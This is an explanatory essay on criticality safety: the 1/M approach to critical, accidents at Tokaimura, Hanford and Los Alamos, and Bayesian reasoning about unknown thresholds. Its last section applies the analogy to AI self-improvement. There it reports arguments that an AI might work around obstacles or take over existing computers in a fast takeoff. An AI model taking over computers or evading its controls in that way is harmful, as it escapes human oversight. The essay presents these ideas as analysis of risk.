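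Of the new plants, TX-1 in Oak Ridge is probably the furthest along. It will make TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny grains of uranium in protective coatings. Dalton (2026), in *Triso-X Reaches Milestone In Advanced Nuclear Fuel Facility Construction*, reports that the NRC granted it a 40-year licence in 2026 and that the main building structure was complete by September. Its owner expects it to be the first new commercial-scale American plant for advanced fuel in more than 50 years.

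Standard Nuclear followed in November 2026, when it sent the US Department of Energy safety analyses for two identical TRISO plants in Tennessee and Idaho, according to World Nuclear News' *Key step in licensing of US TRISO fuel facilities* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Framatome secures first contract for higher enriched fuel* (2026) reports that the NRC decided in July 2026 to let an existing Framatome plant handle uranium enriched up to 10 per cent, up from 6.5 per cent.

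Two of the 22 process accidents, Electrostal and Tokaimura, involved uranium in the HALEU range. Two accidents are too few to estimate a rate, especially as nobody has published a total for how much work plants have done in this range, though it was probably small. TX-1, with a planned output of five tonnes a year, should process as much uranium in about ten weeks as JCO produced for Joyo in just over five years.

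More enriched uranium also leaves less room for error, so JCO's batch limit for it was much lower. A mistake that was harmless with ordinary fuel, such as combining two or three batches, could use up most or all of the margin with HALEU.

The comparison with the 1950s has limits, and it would be a mistake to expect the accident rate of 1960 at the new plants. Today's designers have favourable geometry, tested standards and a full catalogue of accidents to work from, and the NRC and the Department of Energy examine their safety analyses before the plants open. If the reviewers are right that these things caused the fall in the accident rate in the 1960s, the new plants should benefit from them from the first day.

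Applying the rate since 1999 without adjustment would also be a mistake, because that record comes mostly from established plants, and plants are vulnerable during start-up. In Smith's 1989 catalogue, five of the eight process accidents happened when a plant was starting up, restarting after maintenance or taking inventory. The accident at Wood River Junction happened 131 days after the plant opened, before any regulator had visited.

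## What neutron measurements below critical reveal

A crew can locate the critical point without reaching it. If a tank contains a small neutron source, a neutron counter beside the tank would read about 25 times higher at k = 0.98 than at k = 0.5. Such measurements are the best evidence that people can learn where a threshold is from experience below it.

### Why the count rises

Suppose a source releases one neutron into subcritical material. On average that neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. Including the original neutron, the total is

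M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying the whole series by k gives the same series without its first term, so M − kM = 1 and

M = 1/(1 − k)

M is the subcritical multiplication. The formula holds only below k = 1, because from there on the series grows without limit.

| k | M | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.02 |

M grows without limit as the system approaches critical, which makes the critical point hard to predict from a graph of M. Experimenters therefore plot 1/M, which equals 1 − k and falls to zero when k reaches 1.

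Crews seldom know how many neutrons their source emits, so they can't calculate M directly. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) gives the usual solution, which is to divide a reference count taken at the start by each later count. The ratio begins at 1 whatever the true value of M, but it reaches zero at the same point as 1/M.

At Tokaimura, the tank was at about k = 0.96 after six batches, so it was already multiplying neutrons about 25-fold, but the crew had no instrument that could show this.

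### The approach to critical

*Course Logistics* (Harms, 2015), the slides for a US government training course at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, describes how a crew uses the plot. The experiment's uranium fuel rods stand in a tank and need water around them to go critical. The crew loads some rods into the dry tank, gets the safety rods ready to drop, and leaves the room. They flood the tank remotely, raise the control rod to make the assembly as reactive as possible with those fuel rods loaded, and count neutrons. They drain the tank and lower the rods before anyone goes back in.

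Two counts are enough for a forecast. If L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of rods, and I₁ and I₂ the corresponding values of 1/M, a straight line through the two points reaches zero at

L = L₁ + (L₂ − L₁) × I₁/(I₁ − I₂)

The crew then goes only halfway from the current load to the forecast and counts again. The numbers below are illustrative. They come from Harms's slides, except the last figure in the table, which follows from the same rule.

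| Rods in the tank | Count rate | 1/M, relative to the first count | Forecast critical load | Next load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 664 | 1,000 | 1.0 | – | 836 |
| 836 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,008 | 922 |
| 922 | 3,333 | 0.3 | 1,051 | 987 |
| 987 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 1,117 | 1,052 |

Adding 172 rods to the first load halved 1/M, so another 172 should bring it to zero, at a total of 1,008 rods. The next step adds half of that 172, or 86 rods, for a load of 922. Later counts raised the forecast to 1,051 and then 1,117, so the first forecast was too low, an error that slows the loading but does no harm.

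The Sandia array needs about 1,460 rods to go critical. Harms puts k at about 0.98 with 1,320 rods and 0.99 with 1,388, and a line through those two points reaches 1 at 1,456 rods. The smallest step the course allows is eight rods, which raises k by about 0.001 near critical, or roughly 17 cents. A crew that misjudged the last step by eight rods would still be far below prompt critical.

Precise counts take time because neutrons arrive at random. A count of N is uncertain by about √N, which is 10 per cent for a count of 100 and 1 per cent for a count of 10,000.

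### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's group used this method in 1942 to build the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a racquets court at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite blocks containing lumps of uranium in layers about 10 cm thick. The uranium released enough neutrons spontaneously to serve as the source. Every night the group left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive. In the morning they measured how radioactive it was.

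Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, refined the plot by using R²/A, where R was the pile's effective radius and A was the activity of the foil at its centre. If the material could only just have sustained a chain reaction in an infinitely large pile, theory predicted that A would still rise as the pile grew, in proportion to R². R²/A would stay constant in that case, but would fall to zero as a pile approached criticality.

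The forecasts in the last column come from drawing a straight line through each pair of successive rows.

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | R²/A | Forecast critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The group stopped after the 57th. With all the neutron absorbers removed, k was about 1.0006, or 9 cents above critical.

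The refinement helped most at the beginning. With 1/A alone, the readings at layers 15 and 25 would have given a forecast of 29 layers, which is far too low. By layer 54, the two methods' forecasts differed by less than a fifth of a layer.

Counting neutrons also let the group correct an error in the design. They had planned a larger, roughly spherical pile, and had put it inside a rubberised tent in case they needed to pump out the air to make it critical. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account of the bomb project, the pile's early success showed that the multiplication factors calculated from earlier experiments had been too low. A crew that relied on those calculations without counting neutrons would have reached criticality sooner than it expected.

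Fermi's group had other safeguards besides the forecast. Well before the critical layer, they began keeping cadmium strips in the pile, removing them only once a day to take a measurement. Any one strip was enough to keep the finished pile subcritical. Weights would also pull safety rods into the pile if the neutron intensity passed a set limit. On 2 December, according to Fermi's recollections on the Nuclear Museum's website, the group had set this limit too low, and they broke for lunch. That afternoon they drew out the last control rod in stages, and the intensity rose slowly and kept rising.

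*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, credits the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the physics rather than to visible safety measures. Fermi announced beforehand which movement of the rod would make the intensity climb without levelling off. The supplement's explanation is largely right, but the estimate of the pile's critical size from theory alone was too high, and daily neutron counts were needed to correct it.

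The neutron counts could show where the critical point was, but not how fast the reaction would grow beyond it. Fermi needed to know about delayed neutrons to predict that. The essay also points out that some unknown effect might have appeared only at higher intensity. It gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test whose designers thought one form of lithium in the bomb was inert. The lithium reacted, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted.

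### How the plot can mislead

When the curve bends the other way, the forecast is too high, and a crew that trusts it may add too much. In an example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), operators withdraw a control rod from a reactor.

| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | 1/M, relative to the first count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.42 |
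| 12 | 500 | 0.10 |

The reactor goes critical at about 13 inches, but a line through the first two points gives a forecast of 22. An operator who went halfway to that forecast would stop at 12 inches, just short of critical, and one who went two-thirds of the way would go past it. The forecast is too high because the first inches of a rod's travel usually have little effect on k. The reading at 4 inches brings the forecast down to about 13, so an operator who starts with small steps has time to find the mistake.

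A badly placed counter can cause a worse error. A counter very close to the source might pick up 900 counts a minute directly, plus 100/(1 − k) from the material (these numbers are also illustrative). It would read 1,100 at k = 0.5 and 1,400 at k = 0.8, and a line through the reciprocals of those readings would reach zero at k = 1.9. Even a crew following the halfway rule would then go far past prompt critical. Counters in several positions would give conflicting forecasts, which would expose the problem.

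The plot also needs a source strong enough to start chains promptly. Lady Godiva, a bare sphere of enriched uranium at Los Alamos, had no added source. Its operators used it to make short neutron bursts and routinely assembled it to about 70 cents above critical just to get enough neutrons to measure. On 3 February 1954, somebody apparently added more reactivity by mistake before a chain had started, and the burst was about six times the normal size.

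A similar reactor at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland had a rod that passed through a more reactive position on the way to its final one. The rod had probably done this on earlier runs too, but without a strong neutron source there was no sign of the danger. McLaughlin and colleagues think the rod had reached its final position on those runs before a stray neutron started a chain reaction, so the operators saw only ordinary bursts. On 6 September 1968 a chain reaction started sooner. The burst was more than three times the planned size, and the inside of the core reached its melting point.

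Neutron counters also have to be operating to give a warning. On 11 March 1963, two men at Sarov were adjusting a machine with a plutonium assembly still on it when the two halves closed by accident. The automatic shutdown did not respond because its detectors were not working. The men had also skipped required measurements, made on a separate machine, that would have shown how reactive the assembly was. They received about 370 and 550 rem, and both survived. Even a working counter is of limited use if it warns too late, as Daghlian's did.

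Finally, the crew has to plot the quantity that is bringing the system closer to critical. At Novosibirsk nobody was measuring the uranium crust or the bulging of the tanks, so there was nothing to plot. In other cases the obvious quantity is the wrong one to plot. A collection of criticality anomalies from PNNL, a US government laboratory, includes an array of metal pieces that can become critical when uranium-238 dilutes the uranium-235, a danger that someone tracking only the amount of uranium-235 would miss.

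### Hanford, 16 November 1951

The neutron count takes longer to settle after each change when the pile is close to critical. Fermi found that the pile needed about four hours to get most of the way to a steady reading when one control strip was a centimetre from its critical position. A crew that reads the counter too early gets too low a count and therefore overestimates the critical point.

A crew at Hanford was measuring the critical mass of plutonium solution in an aluminium sphere 20 inches (51 cm) across, which held 1.15 kg of plutonium and was 93 per cent full. The crew was withdrawing a cadmium safety rod in steps by remote control but did not wait long enough between steps. The solution went supercritical and produced 8 × 10¹⁶ fissions. McLaughlin and colleagues think the rod, which fell back in automatically, probably helped to stop the reaction.

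Pressure forced some of the solution out through gaskets at the top of the sphere. Nobody was injured, but plutonium contaminated the experimental area. A fire broke out before the cleanup was finished, and the laboratory abandoned the building.

The crew's method required them to wait for the neutron population to respond, but they continued before it could. This accident therefore does not cast doubt on the formula for M.

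### Los Alamos, 1 February 1951

A crew with an accurate reading can still be surprised if the assembly changes shape. At Los Alamos, a crew was measuring how close two cylinders of enriched uranium could come under water before they went critical. The solid cylinder weighed 24.4 kg and the hollow one 38.5 kg. The crew finished the measurement when the neutron multiplication, M, reached 65.5, and then triggered the shutdown.

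The formula gives a k of about 0.985, or about $2.40 below critical. The shutdown system began draining water from the tank, dropped a cadmium screen, and started lifting the solid cylinder out of the water with compressed air. The lift took effect first. The solid cylinder had been slightly too low, so raising it aligned it better with the hollow one, and the rush of water pushed the two closer together. Within moments the assembly was prompt critical, so the shutdown had added at least $3.40 of reactivity.

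The excursion produced about 10¹⁷ fissions. The counters jammed, and the crew saw a cloud of vapour on their television screen. They were a safe distance away and received no dose. The uranium blistered slightly, and the laboratory was using the area again two days later.

The air lift dated from 1949, when the machine tested only one piece of metal at a time. Lifting a single piece out of the water removed its reflector and made it less reactive. Staff later added a support for a second piece, which changed the effect the lift could have. Successful shutdowns with one piece therefore did not show whether the lift would work with two.

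The value of 65.5 was sound evidence about the cylinders only in the positions where the crew had measured them, not in those they would pass through on the way out. An experimenter could have found the danger by measuring M at several points along the cylinder's path, starting with the pieces farther apart.

A similar accident happened at Oak Ridge on 26 May 1954, while a crew was slowly adding uranium solution to a tall cylinder. A narrower cylinder in the middle, covered in cadmium to absorb neutrons, came loose at the top and tipped against the outer wall, where it absorbed fewer neutrons. In less than half a second the solution was well past critical, although the crew had added hardly any more. Thick shielding kept every dose below 1 rem.

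### From critical masses to plant limits

Plants could not usually run an approach to critical on every tank, and they had good reason not to try, because a measurement applies only to the conditions at the time. Schlesser's training manual notes that a bare system at k ≈ 0.8 may go critical if something reflects enough neutrons back into it. The multiplication M of such a system would be only 5 before a flood, and there might be no time to take another reading during it.

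Instead, laboratories took assemblies to critical, or close to it, and plants used the results to set limits. According to Hugh Paxton's history in the same manual, engineers designed the wartime plants before there was enough enriched uranium or plutonium for such experiments, so they allowed generous margins. In early 1946 an Oak Ridge team went to Los Alamos and used small cubes of a uranium compound, mixed with blocks of plastic, to imitate the uranium deposits that might form in Oak Ridge's enrichment plant. Hanford later measured plutonium solutions for its own processing plant.

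In 1947 Los Alamos tested the storage of weapon parts. Staff arranged the entire stockpile in arrays of up to 27 units inside concrete enclosures, which they closed by remote control. They also measured multiplication in a real storage vault while filling it. One point on the plot is an outlier, apparently because four people were in the corridor at the time.

Specialists from the critical experiments worked with process engineers to turn such results into guidance for plants, beginning with the *Nuclear Safety Guide* of 1957. The minimum critical masses in solution are about 800 grams of uranium-235 and 500 grams of plutonium. The corresponding safety limits are 760 and 480 grams, about 5 and 4 per cent lower. By the rule of thumb for converting mass into k, both limits are still at about k = 0.985, the same as at Los Alamos just before the shutdown. Plants normally operate much further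 below critical to leave room for mistakes.

Clark observed in *Criticality Studies* (1961) that safety was easy if plants stayed well below the estimated critical sizes, but that there was economic pressure to approach them. With larger batches, a plant needs to process fewer of them. Good measurements showed managers where the danger lay and allowed them to work closer to it with some confidence.

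A limit protects people only while the plant keeps to it, so designers added the double contingency rule. Under this rule, a criticality accident must be impossible unless at least two unlikely, independent changes happen at the same time. Suppose a plant keeps concentrated solution in narrow vessels and allows only dilute solution in a wide tank. The plant breaks the rule if a single mix-up can send concentrated solution to the tank, but it may comply if a locked valve and a separate check on concentration would both have to fail first.

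The rule makes an accident much less likely if the two changes are independent. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of being present on a given day, both would be present on about 1 day in 10,000. But a hidden fault can last for years. Once a valve has failed unnoticed, the plant has only the concentration check left, and the chance of both changes being present on any day rises to 1 in 100.

McLaughlin and colleagues found more than one cause behind each of the 22 process accidents, so the need for several failures was not enough to prevent them. The changes also have to be unlikely, and staff have to look for the first one and correct it before the second occurs. When a plant follows the rule properly, its staff can name the two changes that would have to occur and inspectors can check whether either already has, so the case for its safety does not need to rest on its years without an accident.

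## The probability argument for an unknown threshold

Most plant crews had no neutron counts to forecast the critical point with, and knew only that nothing had gone wrong at the levels they had tried. How safe they should have expected the next level to be depends on what they had reason to believe about the threshold beforehand.

### The risk of the next step

Suppose an accident happens as soon as some quantity, such as the mass of uranium in a tank, passes a fixed but unknown threshold T. Let F(x) be the probability that someone gives, before the work begins, to T being at or below level x. Statisticians call F the prior distribution. If operation at x turns out to be safe, T must be above x, which had a probability of 1 − F(x). The probability that T lay within the next d units was F(x + d) − F(x). The chance that a further step of size d crosses the threshold is therefore

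risk of the step = [F(x + d) − F(x)] / [1 − F(x)]

The table applies this formula to steps of 10 under three priors. Under the uniform prior, T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Under the exponential prior, T has a mean of 50 and no upper limit. Under the long-tailed prior, the chance that T exceeds x is 1/(1 + x/50), which is a half at x = 50 and a fifth at x = 200.

| Safe so far up to | Uniform | Exponential | Long-tailed |
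|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 20% | 18% | 9% |
| 80 | 50% | 18% | 7% |
| 200 | – | 18% | 4% |

The same safe record can make the next step seem riskier, equally risky or less risky, depending on the prior. Under both the uniform and long-tailed priors, T is initially as likely to be below 50 as above it. But after safe operation at 50, the next step is more than twice as risky under the uniform prior as under the long-tailed one.

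Under the uniform prior, the risk rises because T must be below 100 and each safe step leaves a smaller range in which it could lie. The exponential prior has no such limit, so going from 80 to 90 is exactly as risky as going from 0 to 10. The long-tailed prior suits someone who thinks every unit carries the same risk but does not know how large that risk is, so each safe unit is evidence that the risk is small. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a formula of this form for software that has run without failure for some time.

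Some risks do fall in this way. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses measurements in which an AI agent's chance of failing in each minute falls the longer it has worked on a task. He points out that this makes agents less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest.

Safe operation is good news even though the risk per step rises. Under the uniform prior, the chance that level 60 is past the threshold is 60 per cent at the start and 20 per cent after safe operation at 50. The crew can reasonably worry less about level 60 than it did at the start, but more about the next ten units than it did about the first ten.

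There may also be no threshold. Pannell notes, in a blog post on environmental management, that people usually do not know for sure whether a clear-cut threshold exists. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there is no threshold and that there is one with the uniform prior. After safe operation at 80, the chance that there is no threshold rises from 50 to 83 per cent, but the risk of the next step also rises, from 5 to 8 per cent. That person could correctly become more doubtful that a threshold exists and more cautious about the next step.

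Economists have used the uniform prior for policy questions. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) assumed that the temperature at which the climate would shift irreversibly was equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C of warming since 1900. Their formula gives the next tenth of a degree a 2.8 per cent chance of crossing the threshold from the 2005 temperature, 4.4 per cent from 2°C of warming and 7.9 per cent from 3°C.

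Taking smaller steps does not reduce the chance of crossing a sharp threshold. Under the uniform prior, going from 50 to 60 has a 20 per cent chance of crossing it, whether the crew takes one step or ten one-unit steps. The chance of getting through all ten steps is 49/50 × 48/49 × … × 40/41, or 80 per cent. Small steps do limit how far the crew overshoots, which affects how severe a criticality accident is, and they give the crew more chances to take a measurement and stop.

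### More runs at the same level

Repeating the same operation is a different kind of evidence from moving to a higher level. Suppose every run has the same unknown chance of an accident, and that beforehand every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n safe runs, the chance that the next one is also safe is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives an average risk on the next run of about 0.1 per cent after 1,000 safe runs and 0.05 per cent after 2,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound instead, which falls from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent.

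If workers dissolved the 400 or so batches at Tokaimura in much the same way, Laplace's rule is a reasonable way to treat them, and it gives a risk of about 0.25 per cent for one more. The pours into the precipitation tank were not repeated trials, because each took the tank to a new level. Someone who counted the six safe pours as successes anyway would put the risk of the seventh at one in eight. This is mathematically the same as adopting a long-tailed prior with the size of one step in place of the 50. They would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that each further step is safer than the last.

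If the threshold is sharp and the accident immediate, a single safe run at level 50 proves that T is above 50. A thousand more runs at that level provide no further information about whether level 50 or level 60 is safe. Under the uniform prior, the risk of going from 50 to 60 is 20 per cent after either one run or 1,001.

Additional runs are more useful when operation past the threshold only sometimes causes an accident. Suppose a plant starts directly at 50, with the uniform prior, and each run past the threshold has a 1 per cent chance of an accident.

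| Safe runs at level 50 | Chance that 50 is past the threshold | Chance that 60 is past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 27% | 41% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 21% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 20% |

The first thousand runs at level 50 make it almost certain that this level is safe. They also make level 60 much more likely to be safe, but only by ruling out a threshold below 50. The remaining 20 per cent risk at level 60 is the chance that T lies between 50 and 60, and no number of further runs at 50 can reduce it.

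Even at a fixed level, showing that a risk is very low takes a very long period of safe operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered airliner software, which is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that an observer who starts with no useful prior knowledge and sees the software run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

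A strong prior belief can replace some of that testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer wants to give a 50 per cent chance of a million hours without failure after a test of only a thousand hours. The observer must already give a 46 per cent chance before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

Butler and Finelli (1993) came to a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

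When there are few or no failures, the choice of prior can dominate the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that this can lead to dangerously unsound reasoning, and uses conservative Bayesian inference to guard against it. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

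Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and assumes nothing else about its failure rate. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this assigns 90 per cent probability to a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 10 per cent to a rate just above one in 1,000. Even with this prior, 1,000 safe runs raise the assessor's confidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 runs from 90 to 96 per cent, because a system with the higher failure rate would have had only a 37 per cent chance of completing them.

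The same treatment gives a very different result for an unknown threshold. Suppose the assessor is 80 per cent confident that T is above 60, and the plant then operates safely at 50. The most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 20 per cent of the probability just above 50, so safe operation at 50 rules none of it out. Confidence that 60 is safe stays at 80 per cent, however many times the plant runs safely at 50.

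The method's results are only as reliable as the records it uses. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied monitors that decide whether a self-driving car should intervene. A monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger, and some logs do not record which it did. They found that using such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to allow for the missing detail.

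### When the true level is drifting

When material builds up unnoticed, as it did at Novosibirsk and Windscale, each run seems to repeat the last but brings the system slightly closer to the threshold.

Suppose the uniform prior applies and the crew believes it is staying at 50, but the true level rises by 0.01 with every run. The table compares the risk of the next run with the risk Laplace's rule would give.

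| Safe runs so far | True level | Risk of the next run | Risk by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 90 | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| 4,900 | 99 | 1% | 0.02% |

Early on, Laplace's rule overstates the risk. The two estimates are equal after about 2,500 runs, and after that the rule's estimate keeps falling while the risk rises. After 4,900 runs, the rule understates the risk by a factor of about 50.

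Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant chance.

Outside conditions can also move the threshold. Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, studied coastal groundwater, which seawater can ruin if people pump out too much. If only the water level matters, a level that was safe once will be safe again. But if an accident also depends on chance events, such as the spread of nearby pollution, a level that was safe before may not be safe later.

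Harm can also come long after a threshold is crossed. Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, give the example of species that die out decades or even centuries after people break up their habitat. With such delays, a catastrophe may already be under way before anyone observes harm. Waiting at the same level is then informative, because each year without harm makes it less likely that an earlier step triggered a catastrophe.

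The timing of the steps therefore matters as well as the highest level. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) assumes that crossing an unknown threshold only raises the chance of a catastrophe from then on, and that nobody can observe the crossing. It compares two histories that end at the same level. Survival since the rise is good evidence that the threshold is still ahead if most of the rise happened long ago, but shows almost nothing if most of it happened recently.

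### Decisions about unknown tipping points

The best policy depends on both the risk of going further and the potential gain. Much of the economic work on this follows *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994). In its model, seawater permanently ruins an aquifer if the water falls below an unknown level. Because the danger lies in going lower, the formula for the risk of the next step applies to decreases in the water level.

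Managers who knew the threshold would stop short of it. When the threshold is unknown, Tsur and Zemel found a range of water levels at which the best policy is to hold the level steady, even though managers would pump more if they knew it was safe. Holding the level steady carries no risk in this model, while any further fall might ruin the aquifer. Managers who follow this policy may never find out how much lower they could have gone, and a long safe record at the chosen level gives them no reason to change the policy. In their 2002 paper, the range disappears when chance events can trigger the disaster, because no level is then completely safe.

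*Learning with Abandonment* (2018) considers a company that loses a user for good if it exceeds the user's unknown tolerance, and also finds that the best policy is to hold one level throughout. The chance of keeping the user at a given level is the same whether the company gets there at once or gradually, so the best trade-off between reward and risk is the same in every period. If the reward equals the level and the threshold is uniform from 0 to 100, the company should go straight to 50 and stay there. This carries an even chance of losing the user immediately, a risk that may be tolerable for a newsletter but would be unacceptable for a plutonium plant.

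In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, the possibility of a tipping point raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 to as much as $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide and lowered peak warming from 3.3°C to as little as 2.8°C. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), also gives a reduction in peak warming of up to 0.5°C. Stopping emissions at once was not the best policy in the model, because cutting them is expensive.

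Such advice can depend heavily on the prior. Liski and Salanié report that another climate model, by Lontzek and colleagues, has very different policy implications from Lemoine and Traeger's. One important difference among several is that Lemoine and Traeger put an upper limit on where the threshold could be, so the risk of each further step climbs steeply near that limit, whereas in the other model the risk stays bounded.

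Choosing a policy is also harder when crossing the threshold causes harm only after a delay, or when the crossing is hard to detect. Liski and Salanié found that it can be best to move ahead quickly for a while and then wait to see whether anything happens. But a planner who cares less about distant losses may take more risks when the harm would come later. Tankov (2025) modelled people who are reluctant to cut emissions before a tipping point and cannot be sure whether they have passed it. The best policy in that model alternates between strong and weak phases as the perceived danger changes.

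### How far beyond the tested level people can reason

The most sceptical view is that people can learn nothing about higher levels from a safe record. One argument for this view is that every threshold above the tested level fits the record equally well. Someone who thought a threshold of 55 was twice as likely as one of 95 would have no reason to change that ratio after safe operation at 50.

Taken literally, though, this view is too strong. Someone who thought the threshold might well be below 50 does learn something about level 60 from safe operation at 50, which rules out that possibility. The sceptic is right only about people who never took lower thresholds seriously or who insist on the most pessimistic prior.

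Others argue that people always have some grounds for a prior, and that a record of safe operation can discredit whole theories about the threshold as well as single values of it. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one in which the threshold has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 and one in which the mean is 1,000. The risk of crossing the threshold in the first step, from 0 to 10, is 32 per cent. After safe operation at 50, the theory with the lower mean is very unlikely, and the risk in the next step, from 50 to 60, is 1.4 per cent.

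This reasoning is valid, but it depends on considering the right theories. Someone who added a theory in which the threshold is always at 55 would reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same record. Experience with similar systems could help with the choice of theories, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that such experience may be scarce and that the new system may differ from the old ones in important ways. They apply Laplace's rule to a software development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the rule still gives about an 8 per cent chance that the next product will fall short.

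People can infer much more if they have a theory that links one level to the next, as the 1/M plot does for neutrons. Engineers in other fields rely on similar links. They may test a structure under more stress than it will face in use, so that normal operation stays well within the tested range. Or they may change a trusted design a little at a time and run each version long enough to build up a record. Salako and Muhammad cite recent work that extends this approach to self-driving cars, using safe operation before a software update to support claims about the car afterwards. That work must assume the update is an improvement.

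Such links can fail. Littlewood and Strigini point out that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that cannot bear it. They also argue that stress tests work best when engineers know what counts as stress and the system responds to it smoothly, while software often fails on an unusual combination of inputs.

They propose putting a probability on the assumption itself and, to be cautious, treating the system as failing whenever the assumption is wrong. Suppose a theory gives a 1 per cent risk for the next step, and a crew is 90 per cent sure that the theory applies. The cautious estimate is 0.9 × 1 per cent plus 10 per cent, or about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from doubt about the theory. To bring the estimate down to 2 per cent, the crew would have to be 99 per cent sure that the theory applies.

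More safe runs at the same level seldom reduce that doubt, because they do not test the theory's predictions about other levels. Operators can test those predictions by taking measurements as they move from one level to another, as the team at Chicago Pile-1 did with each new reading.

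## Whether AI has anything like a critical mass

The formulas for an unknown threshold apply to AI only if AI has a threshold. Several writers have argued that it may, and since 1950 they have often explained the idea by comparing AI with a nuclear pile.

### From Turing to the Chicago pile

Alan Turing (1950) used the comparison to answer an objection he traced to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to. On that view, an idea put into a machine causes one response and dies away, like a neutron entering a pile below critical size. Turing suggested that most human minds are also subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive, and that a few are supercritical and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical but offered no evidence that it could, and he called the passage "recitations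 tending to produce belief".

Turing described a chain reaction of ideas within one mind. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him on early computers, proposed a chain of machines, in which a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a still better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky connected Good's idea with Chicago Pile-1. He was telling the story of the pile by 2008, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he treated k, the number of further neutrons that each neutron yields, as a return on investment. Similarly, an AI that works on improving itself gains some ability, which it can use to improve itself further. He sketched three cases.

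| Metaphorical k | Why | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Each gain costs far more computing power than the last | Self-improvement peters out |
| Slightly above 1 | AI is one contributor among many in a growing economy | Growth speeds up gradually |
| Prompt k far above 1 | AI can rewrite its software or take over existing computers | Ability grows too fast for people to keep up |

Because of delayed neutrons, the Chicago pile doubled its output only every two minutes. Yudkowsky calculates that if prompt neutrons alone had given the same multiplication factor, k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI improvements that need new chip factories are like delayed neutrons because they take years to arrive, while a better program is like a prompt neutron because it can go back into use almost at once.

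Yudkowsky said that he did not intend to argue by analogy. He pointed out that an AI with goals might look for a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, argues more narrowly that smooth progress in AI does not rule out a threshold. Some measures of AI ability, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, have risen along a fairly smooth curve. k also rises smoothly as people add uranium, yet when it passes 1, the chain reaction grows instead of dying out, even though the individual fissions are no different.

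A smooth curve doesn't rule out a threshold, but it is just as compatible with there being none. Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as evidence for a threshold. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times as large. That growth was gradual, but only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that our ancestors crossed at least one threshold, though they say nobody knows what it was or how far AI is from anything similar.

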